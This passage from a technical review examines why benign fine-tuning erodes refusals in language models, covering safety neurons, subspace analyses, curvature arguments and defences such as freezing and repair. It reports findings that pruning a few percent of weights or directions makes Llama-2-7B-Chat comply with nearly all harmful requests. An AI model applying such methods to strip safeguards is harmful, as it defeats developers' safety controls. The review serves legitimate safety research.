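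The experiment shows that safety-related learning can be unusually easy to overwrite, but not that refusals are, because none of these tasks measures refusal. The researchers avoided using a chat model because its refusals would have interfered. The largest losses may also be partly due to confusion about how to answer. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell from 91% to 53%, which is close to guessing on a two-way question.

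The losses were also uneven across social groups. On ToxiGenQA, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task the model was trained on next. After CommonsenseQA 2.0, this group's loss was 10.1 points greater than the average. The ranking of the 13 groups after ARC resembled the rankings after the other two tasks, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.46 (1 means the same order). On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst affected of nine categories. These fairly similar rankings suggest that the model had learned some parts of the safety task less securely to begin with, because the ranking should change from task to task if the losses depended mainly on which neurons each new task used. However, the rankings could also be similar because the three question-answering tasks use many of the same neurons.

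Retraining on only 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, brought accuracy nearly back to its original level. This looks like savings, where relearning a task is faster than learning it for the first time, but Ung and colleagues did not compare it with how quickly the model would learn a new safety task.

### Neurons that serve reasoning and safety

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the overlap inside the models. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the paper's *misalignment rate* is the share graded 3 or higher, a lower threshold than in Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate.

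Training on GSM8K raised the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. To test whether reasoning was responsible, the researchers kept the stories in the GSM8K problems but replaced each mathematical question with one the model could answer by copying words from the text. The average change was then close to zero (−0.05 points). The rate still rose by 7.2 points in Mistral-7B and by 13.3 in the larger Mixtral-8x7B, so most of the increase from GSM8K in these two models did not require any mathematics.

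The style of the worked solutions also affected the misalignment rate. When the researchers edited longer solutions to include mental shortcuts, such as accepting a first answer without checking it, the rate rose in all eight models. When they removed those shortcuts, it fell in five. Another possible explanation is therefore that the models learn a careless way of reasoning and apply it to harmful requests too.

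To find safety-critical neurons, Yan and colleagues wrote a second version of each harmful request that ended with an openly criminal purpose. Models refuse the second version more often. Qwen3-4B's misalignment rate, for example, fell from 23% on the first version to 5% on the second. For each pair, the researchers recorded activations in the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers and selected the neurons whose activation rose most from the first version to the second. The neurons selected for every pair are the *safety-critical neurons*.

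Setting these neurons to zero raised the misalignment rate by 13.3 points on average, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random neurons. This is causal evidence that safety and mathematics both depend on these neurons, but it does not show that the neurons do anything specific to either. Zeroing neurons that the model needs for nearly everything would have the same two effects.

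#### How well the change in these neurons predicts unsafe answers

The next step was to measure how fine-tuning changed the safety-critical neurons. Let *a* be a neuron's activation before fine-tuning and *a′* its activation afterwards. Yan and colleagues calculated how much activations shrank on harmful requests and how much they grew on mathematics:

$$\delta^-_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a_j > a'_j}\left|\frac{a_j - a'_j}{a'_j}\,a_j\right| \qquad \delta^+_{\text{math}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'_j > a_j}\left|\frac{a'_j - a_j}{a_j}\,a'_j\right|$$

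They combined the two into the *reciprocal activation shift* (RAS), which is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^-_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\text{math}}}{\delta^-_{\text{safe}} + \delta^+_{\text{math}}}$$

RAS is a harmonic mean, so it is large only if both shifts are large. If both shifts are 2, RAS is 2, but if one is 0.1, RAS is only 0.19. Each sum selects its own neurons, so the neurons that shrink on harmful requests need not be the ones that grow on mathematics. RAS also compares the model before and after training, so it measures damage under way and cannot be used to predict from the original model alone which training will be harmful.

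Yan and colleagues saved eight checkpoints of each model during training on GSM8K and correlated several measures with the change in the misalignment rate. The results for four models were:

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
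| Growth on mathematics only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests only | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Shift in output probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

RAS predicts unsafe answers best on average, and it does much better for safety-critical neurons than for random ones. But growth on mathematics alone predicts them better than RAS in two of the four models, and shrinkage on harmful requests, which should reflect the loss of safety most directly, predicts almost nothing on average. The evidence is also weak. With eight data points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent. In OLMo2-1B, the misalignment rate rose by only 0.3 points over all of training, so there was hardly any damage to predict.

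Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, checked how general the effect is. The two papers share one author. Using 10,000 examples of worked reasoning, the researchers reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-3B, where the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and in Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. They did not reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Their definition requires reasoning to hold steady or improve while safety gets worse, so failing to reproduce the effect does not always mean that a model stayed as safe as before. Ministral did not become more harmful, but its reasoning degraded substantially. Gemma's safety results were mixed.

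### Other searches for safety neurons

Other researchers have found safety neurons that seem to have little to do with mathematics. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, treated each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and selected those whose removal noticeably changed the model's internal activity on every harmful request in a set. Removing these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average rate of harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, fell only from 24.8% to 21.9%, slightly lower than the 22.7% that remained after removing random neurons. In this model, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Yan and colleagues examined only feed-forward layers, which may explain some of the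 disagreement.

That cannot be the whole reason, because Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, also studied feed-forward neurons. They gave three models several kinds of preference training and ranked neurons by how much each kind changed their activations. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, but the ranking for reasoning was much less similar to them. They then copied the activations of roughly 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety. The safety model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, and both results held in all three models.

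This is good evidence that the same neurons can support either behaviour, depending on how active they are. It also fits Qi and colleagues' suggestion that training on helpful answers pushes a model towards answering everything. But Chen and colleagues swapped activations between two finished models, and did not test whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes these neurons lose their safe pattern.

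There is also some doubt about what these methods find. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four of them, each on ten different sets of safety data. They measured agreement by *intersection over union*, the number of components a method selected with all ten sets divided by the number it selected with at least one. For Zhao and colleagues' method, this was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models, but it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after Li, Su and colleagues removed neurons that the method also selected for ordinary instructions.

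Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region. But ten small sets of neurons chosen at random would have almost no neurons in common, so the methods do find some of the same neurons. The sharp drop also implies that the model used most of the neurons common to all ten sets for ordinary instructions too. This supports the view that safety and other tasks share neurons, but it makes it harder to show that refusals compete specifically with mathematics.

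### Freezing and repairing the neurons

If fine-tuning damages refusals by changing shared neurons, freezing those neurons should preserve refusals. Yan and colleagues left this experiment to future work, but Zhao and colleagues tried something close to it. They first gave chat models extra safety training that changed only the safety neurons that did not overlap with *foundation neurons*, which are needed for general tasks. After later fine-tuning on GSM8K, the harmful score was 26 instead of 41 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 41 instead of 79 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Reducing the overlap seems to have helped, but much of the damage remained. These figures alone also do not separate the effect of less overlap from that of the extra safety training.

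Freezing safety-related parts of a model has had limited success. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that freezing safety-critical regions protected a model only against minor changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that freezing whole layers helped when the training data contained a few harmful examples, but not when it contained many.

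These failures do not refute the overlap account, because a neuron's activity can change even when its weights are frozen. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that the frozen and trainable parts of a transformer remain connected through the shared residual stream. Training the other parts can therefore change a frozen neuron's inputs, which can change its activation on a harmful request.

Repairing safety neurons after fine-tuning has worked better. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, took ten fine-tuned models and retrained only the safety neurons identified in the original models. The average success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) also reports less harmful answers after small adjustments to safety neurons in fine-tuned models. Changing a few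 neurons is evidently enough to bring refusals back. But fine-tuning may have weakened refusals elsewhere in the model, since new safety training could build them in these neurons regardless of where the damage occurred. *NeST* also reports a drop in the jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% in text-only models without this downstream fine-tuning, so the method adds resistance that the models did not have before.

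Zhu and colleagues intervened during fine-tuning, on directions instead of neurons. With the same difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues had used, they computed a safety direction from refusals and compliant answers, and a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions. In the two Qwen models that showed the effect, the cosine between these directions was negative across the middle and later layers, so a shift towards better reasoning was also a slight shift away from refusal. It was a weak relationship, with an average size of about 0.13. The researchers then added a penalty to the training error for any movement along the safety direction *Ŝ*:

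$$E_{\text{total}} = E + \gamma \cdot \text{average over layers of } \big[(\mathbf{h}_{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}})\cdot \hat{S}\big]^2$$

With the penalty, the fine-tuned 3B model fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests instead of 20.3%, and the 7B model fulfilled 11.3% instead of 25.3%. These rates were about the same as before fine-tuning or slightly lower. The models' scores on a test of graduate-level science were 2 to 4 points below those of the original models. *RefusalGuard* likewise reports that preserving refusal-related representations during fine-tuning substantially improves safety in several model families.

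This is the best evidence here that a shift in representations contributes to the loss of refusals. It is weaker evidence about what causes the shift, because the penalty resists any movement along the safety direction, whether it comes from shared neurons or something else. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers almost eliminated the movement in those layers but did not restore safety, because later layers still shifted, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to fourteen layers. The fine-tuned 7B model had produced its harmful answers mainly when it reasoned at length, and the penalty made it reason at length less often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this change in how the model answered rather than from direct protection of its refusals.

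## The view that safety has no directions of its own

Zhu and colleagues preserved refusals by protecting one direction in a model's activations. Several other defences protect directions in the weights. They are based on the assumption that safety training changed the weights along a few directions that affect little besides safety. If so, a developer could block later changes along those directions and let the model learn freely along all the others. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set of directions, called a *subspace*, and did not find one. In the five models they studied, the directions that most affected safety also strongly affected useful learning. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, which would mean that these defences have no separate set of directions to protect.

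The overlap account requires only that refusals and the new task share some directions. Training on the task can then damage refusals even if refusals also have directions of their own, though Ponkshe and colleagues found no sign of such directions.

### Splitting a weight change into directions

Alignment training turns a base model with weights $W_0$ into a chat model with weights $W_A$. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted one from the other to get the *alignment update*, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$. They then used *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

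$$\Delta_A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece changes the layer's response to one input pattern, *v*, by adding a multiple of one output pattern, *u*. The size of that change is σ, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The output patterns are orthogonal, and the first *k* of them are the main directions of the alignment update. If $U_k$ is the matrix with these directions as its columns, multiplying by $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the part that lies in their span and removes the rest.

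The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data and split the resulting update in the same way:

$$\Delta_T = P_k\,\Delta_T + (I - P_k)\,\Delta_T$$

This let them add back only the part of the update along alignment's main directions, or only the part orthogonal to them. If the main directions were specific to safety, harmful training should change the model mostly along them, and removing that part of the update should make the model safer without making it less useful.

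The *energy* of an update is the sum of its squared entries, written ‖Δ‖². The *energy-kept ratio* is the share of the energy that survives the projection:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k\,\Delta_T\|^2}{\|\Delta_T\|^2}$$

To compare two updates with each other, the researchers used *mode subspace overlap* (MSO). For each update, they took the smallest number of main directions that together hold a chosen share of its energy. This gives two sets of directions, $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ members:

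$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the sets are orthogonal and 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller one. Random subspaces in *d* dimensions have an average overlap of max($k_V$, $k_W$)/*d*.

As an example, suppose the alignment update is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its main direction is (1, 0), which holds 9/10 of the energy. Suppose a later update has the columns (3, 4) and (0, 0). Projecting it onto (1, 0) reduces the first column to (3, 0), so the energy-kept ratio is 9/25 = 0.36. Removing that part instead leaves (0, 4), which holds the other 0.64 of the energy.

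To find the MSO at an energy share of 90%, we need one direction from each update: (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so the overlap is again 0.36. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance in two dimensions, but in 2,000 dimensions it would be 720 times the chance level of 0.0005. If we raise the energy share to 95%, the alignment update needs both of its directions. These span the plane, so the overlap is 1 whatever the other update is. An MSO value therefore means little without its chance level. MSO also ignores sign, because reversing an update leaves its directions unchanged, so training that strengthens refusals and training that weakens them can overlap completely.

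### Useful and harmful training along the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues studied three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two Llama models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

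The energy-kept ratio rose in a straight line with the number of directions kept. It was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and alignment's main directions kept no more energy than random ones. Harmful training therefore did not favour the directions that alignment had changed most. But those directions had more effect for the same energy. These are the results of keeping half of the directions, either the main half or a random half of the alignment update's own directions:

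| Model | Accuracy before → after full update | Main half | Random half | Harmfulness before → after full update | Main half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
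| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In all five models, the main half raised both accuracy and harmfulness more than the random half did. The researchers take this to suggest that alignment's main directions are simply those in which weight changes have large effects, good or bad.

However, as a share of the full effect, the main half's advantage over the random half was greater for harmfulness than for accuracy in four of the five models. In Llama 2 7B, the main half produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half, and 60% of the full gain in accuracy, compared with 50%. "Alike" is therefore too strong a word for these results, and alignment's main directions may matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics. This is only a hint, because the differences in accuracy are just one or two points.

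The researchers next tested whether they could filter the harm out of a mixed update. They fine-tuned the aligned models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along alignment's main directions. As they removed more directions, usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced usefulness faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. Keeping only the main directions did not separate the two either. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. With only the main half of the directions, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, about a third of the gain in accuracy and two fifths of the rise in harmfulness.

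The two smaller Qwen models kept their scores on a general-knowledge test throughout and rarely refused harmless requests, so the fall in harmfulness did not come from incoherent answers or from refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time also failed to separate safety from usefulness in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model.

Both experiments used deliberately harmful data. The researchers did not report how harmful the models became after training on mathematics alone, or whether projection changed that. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning.

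### Which updates resemble each other

Ponkshe and colleagues used MSO to compare the alignment, useful and harmful updates in five models. Every pair overlapped more than chance, and the useful and harmful updates generally overlapped most. The harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model, although one might expect them to share directions because training on harmful answers undoes alignment.

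Some of the similarity between the useful and harmful updates may have a simpler explanation than a lack of safety directions. Both updates started from the aligned model and came from short training runs with the same settings, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of the base model.

A second comparison partly answers the objection. The researchers made their own *safety update* by training base models only on the answers that BeaverTails labels as safe. This update overlapped most with the useful update and much less with the harmful one, although the safety and useful updates had different starting points. But the safety training reduced harmfulness only from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama 2 7B, while the companies' own chat versions scored 2.80 and 1.74. An update that improves safety so little may not be a good place to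 look for safety directions. The researchers also repeated the weight experiments on a Llama 3.2 1B model that they trained with direct preference optimisation, with similar results.

The fourth experiment compared activations instead of weights. The researchers ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and calculated the MSO between the resulting activations. All the sets overlapped more than they would by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, as they should if harmful prompts had their own subspace.

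A model can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts even when overlap of this kind is high. Suppose every harmful request produced the activations (10, 1) and every harmless one (10, −1). The main directions of the two sets would be almost the same, with an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second number would separate them perfectly. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction, gives (0, 2), which leaves out the large activation that both sets share. A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in the same way.

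Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model has directions that strongly control refusal, but they deny that these directions affect only safety or that they form a stable subspace that survives fine-tuning. Their evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports their concluding statement that safety is "not linearly separable".

### Weights that refusals cannot do without

The strongest opposing evidence comes from removing weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues estimated how much the error on a set of examples would change if they set a given weight to zero:

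$$I(w) = \left|\,w \cdot \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}\right|$$

One study scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat twice, once for its importance to refusals and once for its importance to ordinary instructions, and selected the weights that scored highly only for refusals. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, made the model comply with almost all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

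Wei and colleagues did the same with directions. They removed six directions that mattered for refusals, after taking out any part of them that lay along the 96 directions most important for ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 71% of harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. They counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, which may overstate the harm, but the unchanged accuracy suggests the model still worked normally. Some of what refusals depend on therefore seems to be separate from general ability. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, also found safety concentrated in a small share of the same model's weights.

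However, this separate part appeared only after Wei and colleagues had subtracted everything that ordinary instructions also used. When they removed the weights that scored highest for refusals without subtracting anything, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the direction most important for refusals, out of 4,096, reduced it to 38%. The weights that matter most for refusals therefore matter for nearly everything else too, much as Ponkshe and colleagues claim. They looked at the largest directions of an update, so they could easily have missed a small remainder like the one Wei and colleagues isolated.

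The toy network with four hidden units shows that refusals can have a weight of their own and still be easy to damage. Its readout weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the harmful request is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the harmless one is (1, 1, 0, 0). Only the harmful request uses the third weight. Setting that weight to zero halves the harmful request's refusal score and leaves the harmless request's score unchanged, so by the removal test it is a pure safety weight. Yet training on the harmless request also halves the harmful request's score, because it changes the first weight, which both requests use. Freezing the third weight would not prevent this, since the training does not change that weight.

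This may partly explain why freezing worked so poorly for Wei and colleagues. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, their model complied with 94% of harmful requests. When they froze the highest-ranked safety weights, up to 67% of all the weights, it still complied with 89%. With only ten examples, freezing that many weights reduced the rate from 53% to 23%.

### Layers that seem to hold refusals

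Other researchers have tried to locate refusals by layer. Lee and colleagues removed refusals from six models by training them on harmful examples, then copied the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model as it answered. This restored refusals if the layer was beyond a certain depth. As a defence, they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. With 100 harmful examples, the models still lost their refusals, and the damage now appeared in higher layers. Freezing the "safety layers" that an earlier study had identified worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Training can evidently damage refusals at depths other than the one where they can be restored.

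In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights instead of activations from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. They also ran six searches in which they copied feed-forward layers in blocks of four, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six.

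The location is less clear than it looks, because the blocks did not work independently. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals. In one model, copying all the feed-forward weights restored proper refusals but also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests. The main tests used at most 30 harmful prompts each, though the researchers also checked the patterns on a larger set of 100. They chose all of these prompts because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model did not.

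The importance of feed-forward layers here conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat were in attention layers. Which layers matter may depend on how a model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse by three methods: ordinary written examples, examples with explicit reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusals was an attention head after training on ordinary examples and a feed-forward layer after training with reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over many feed-forward layers. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary examples and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning.

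The preference training used a smaller and partly different dataset, so the method was not the only thing that varied. But if the location of safety weights changes with the training method, finding them in one model doesn't reliably show where they are in another, even one with the same architecture.

### Looking for structure among sparse features

The main directions of a weight change are only one way to divide up what a model has learned. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, chosen from many thousands. Researchers try to match each feature to a recognisable topic or function. These features need not be orthogonal or account for much of the total activity.

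Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used them to study Gemma 3 1B after separate training on four tasks, one of which was refusing harmful requests. After the refusal training, the activations in a late layer were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals, but the similarity of the features fell to 0.71. Comparing raw activations can therefore miss large changes in a model's less prominent directions.

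Chopra also reports that refusal training altered 30 features in an early layer and only 10 in a late one, while none of the other tasks altered more features in the early layer than in the late one. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study listed the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the difference is between three such directions and one. Only 2 of the 40 altered features concerned safety. The others concerned reasoning, formatting, code and unrelated topics, so even at the level of features, learning to refuse mostly changed those that serve other purposes.

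*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) presents a more optimistic view. It proves that sparse features can reveal a safety subspace that a direct search of the activations would always recover with some error. But the proof assumes that a certain set of features is relevant to safety, so it shows how one could find such a subspace, not that real models have one. A proof in *LSSF* (2026), another subspace-based safety method, likewise assumes that the changes that suppress general abilities have no effect on safety, a separation that Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find.

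Some separation may be possible if developers train for it. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave chat models extra refusal training with LoRA. They report that the added weights acted largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the LoRA training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 34.5% to 1.2%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights on the same refusals reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy fell to 60.4%.

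The entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from how companies usually train their models, rather than from anything unavoidable in transformers. But Mou and colleagues tested whether learning to refuse damages a model's mathematical ability, not whether later benign fine-tuning damages its refusals. A safety update that is orthogonal to the model's existing weights could still overlap with whatever the model learns next.

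## The view that curvature bends training into safety-sensitive directions

Even if refusals depended on a few directions of their own, and the first step of fine-tuning were orthogonal to them, later steps might not be. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless training can damage refusals in this way, because the gradient changes as the weights move, and a path that starts orthogonal to the sensitive directions can curve into them. If they are right, two tasks that do not interfere at first can begin to interfere during training.

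### Why a random update should do little harm

The argument begins with a reason to expect no damage at all. Suppose a model has *n* weights, and its refusals are sensitive only to movement within a subspace of *d* directions. A random update spreads its squared length evenly over all *n* directions on average. If *P* keeps only the part of an update that lies in the sensitive subspace, a random update **u** of length 1 has

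$$\text{average of } \|P\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \frac{d}{n}$$

With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, this share is one millionth, so the update moves the model only about 0.001 along those directions.

How much damage this movement does depends on the *Fisher information matrix*, a table of how strongly small weight changes, singly and together, alter a model's output probabilities. To calculate it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of each response *y* to a prompt *x*, multiplies the gradient by itself to form a matrix, and averages the results:

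$$F = \text{average of } \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}$$

If the model already gives the ideal responses to harmful requests, *F* can serve as the curvature matrix in Ung and colleagues' formula for the rise in error after a small weight change:

$$\Delta E_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Each eigenvalue of *F* is the curvature along its eigenvector. The *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. A random update does damage in proportion to the average of all *n* eigenvalues, which is tiny if only a few of them are large.

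Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. The simplest explanation is that its updates are not random and may point partly along the sensitive directions from the first step. If they do, movement along those directions grows in proportion to training time *t*, and the damage grows as *t*². The overlap account already covers this case. The curvature argument is about updates that avoid the sensitive directions at first.

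### The three conditions and the fourth-power law

Let **g** be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start of training. Let *H* be the matrix of that error's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. The *d* largest eigenvalues of *F* are each at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
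2. The first update is nearly orthogonal to these directions: $\|P\mathbf{g}\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. Curvature turns the path towards them: $\|F^{1/2} P H \mathbf{g}\| \ge \gamma$.

In the third part, *H***g** is the rate at which the update turns, and *P* keeps the component that points into the sensitive subspace. Multiplying by *F*<sup>1/2</sup> gives more weight to directions where movement does more damage.

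To see what follows, treat training as continuous movement, with *t* roughly equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −**g**, and this velocity changes at the rate *H***g**. As with a moving object, the distance covered depends on the velocity at the start and on the acceleration:

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H\mathbf{g} + \text{terms in } t^3 \text{ and higher}$$

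The first part moves the model at most ε*t* within the sensitive subspace. The second, after weighting by *F*, contributes at least γ*t*²/2. The damage is half the square of the weighted movement, so once the second part dominates, it is at least about

$$\Delta E_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4$$

This can happen even in a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at zero. The error on refusals is 50*b*², so it does not depend on *a* and has a curvature of 100 along *b*. The error on the new task is −*a* − *ab*. At the start, changing *b* has no effect on the new task, so the first step changes only *a*. Once *a* is positive, raising *b* also lowers the error on the new task, so training begins to raise *b*. At *t* = 0.1, *b* is about 0.005 and the error on refusals is 0.00125. At *t* = 0.2, *b* is about 0.02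 and the error on refusals is 0.02, which is 16 times as large after twice the training time. Here γ is 10, and the formula gives the same two errors.

In a real model, a path can turn like this because the gradient is an average over many training examples. Suppose one example pushes a safety-related weight up and another pushes it down equally hard. The two pushes cancel in the average, so the weight doesn't move. If the model learns the first example sooner, that example's push fades and the second begins to move the weight. Both examples overlapped with refusals from the beginning, but averaging hid the overlap. At least some of the drift that the theory attributes to curvature could therefore come from ordinary overlap between refusals and individual examples.

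### How far the proof reaches

The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which the theory assumes. Only a small part of a random turn would lie in the sensitive subspace, as with a random update, so something must make the path turn towards that subspace in particular. When the theory first appeared in February 2026, it presented the loss of safety as structurally inevitable once the conditions held. In June, Turbal and colleagues described the conditions more cautiously, as sufficient for a loss of safety and as showing when protection based on the first step alone can fail.

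In independent work, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient descent on an error whose curvature is much higher in some directions than in others. The gradient at first tends to point less along the high-curvature directions, but later it points more along them and stays that way. However, these are high-curvature directions of the error that the training is reducing, and they need not be the directions on which refusals depend.

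Even when all three conditions hold, the guaranteed movement is only γ*t*²/2 − ε*t*, before higher-order terms, because the first update may have a small component that opposes the later turn. This is positive only once *t* exceeds 2ε/γ. That threshold is missing a factor, because γ includes the weighting by *F* and ε does not. The detailed proof multiplies ε by the square root of the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight model, suppose the first step also pushes *b* in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.01. The simple formula gives a threshold of *t* = 0.002, but *b* returns to zero at *t* = 0.02, as the corrected formula predicts.

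The expansion is also valid only for short times and near an optimum for safety, and these two requirements can conflict. The proof allows for an error that may grow as *t*³. For small *t*, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴, so this error could outweigh the damage that the proof is meant to guarantee. The fourth-power law therefore also has to assume that the *t*³ error is negligible. In the two-weight model, the *t*³ error is zero because the error on refusals is a pure square.

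In one published form of the result, the damage is proportional to λγ²*t*⁴. But γ already includes the curvature of the safety error, so multiplying by λ counts that curvature twice. In the two-weight model, this would make the calculated damage 100 times too large. The formula should either omit λ or define γ as a measure of the turn without the weighting by *F*.

The sensitive directions may also rotate as the weights change. Accounting for this rotation subtracts another term that grows as *t*², so the result holds only if the path turns into the subspace strongly enough to outweigh the rotation. Rotation could also weaken defences that remove the sensitive part of each update, since directions calculated once at the start may become out of date.

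### Fisher measurements and the Overlap Score

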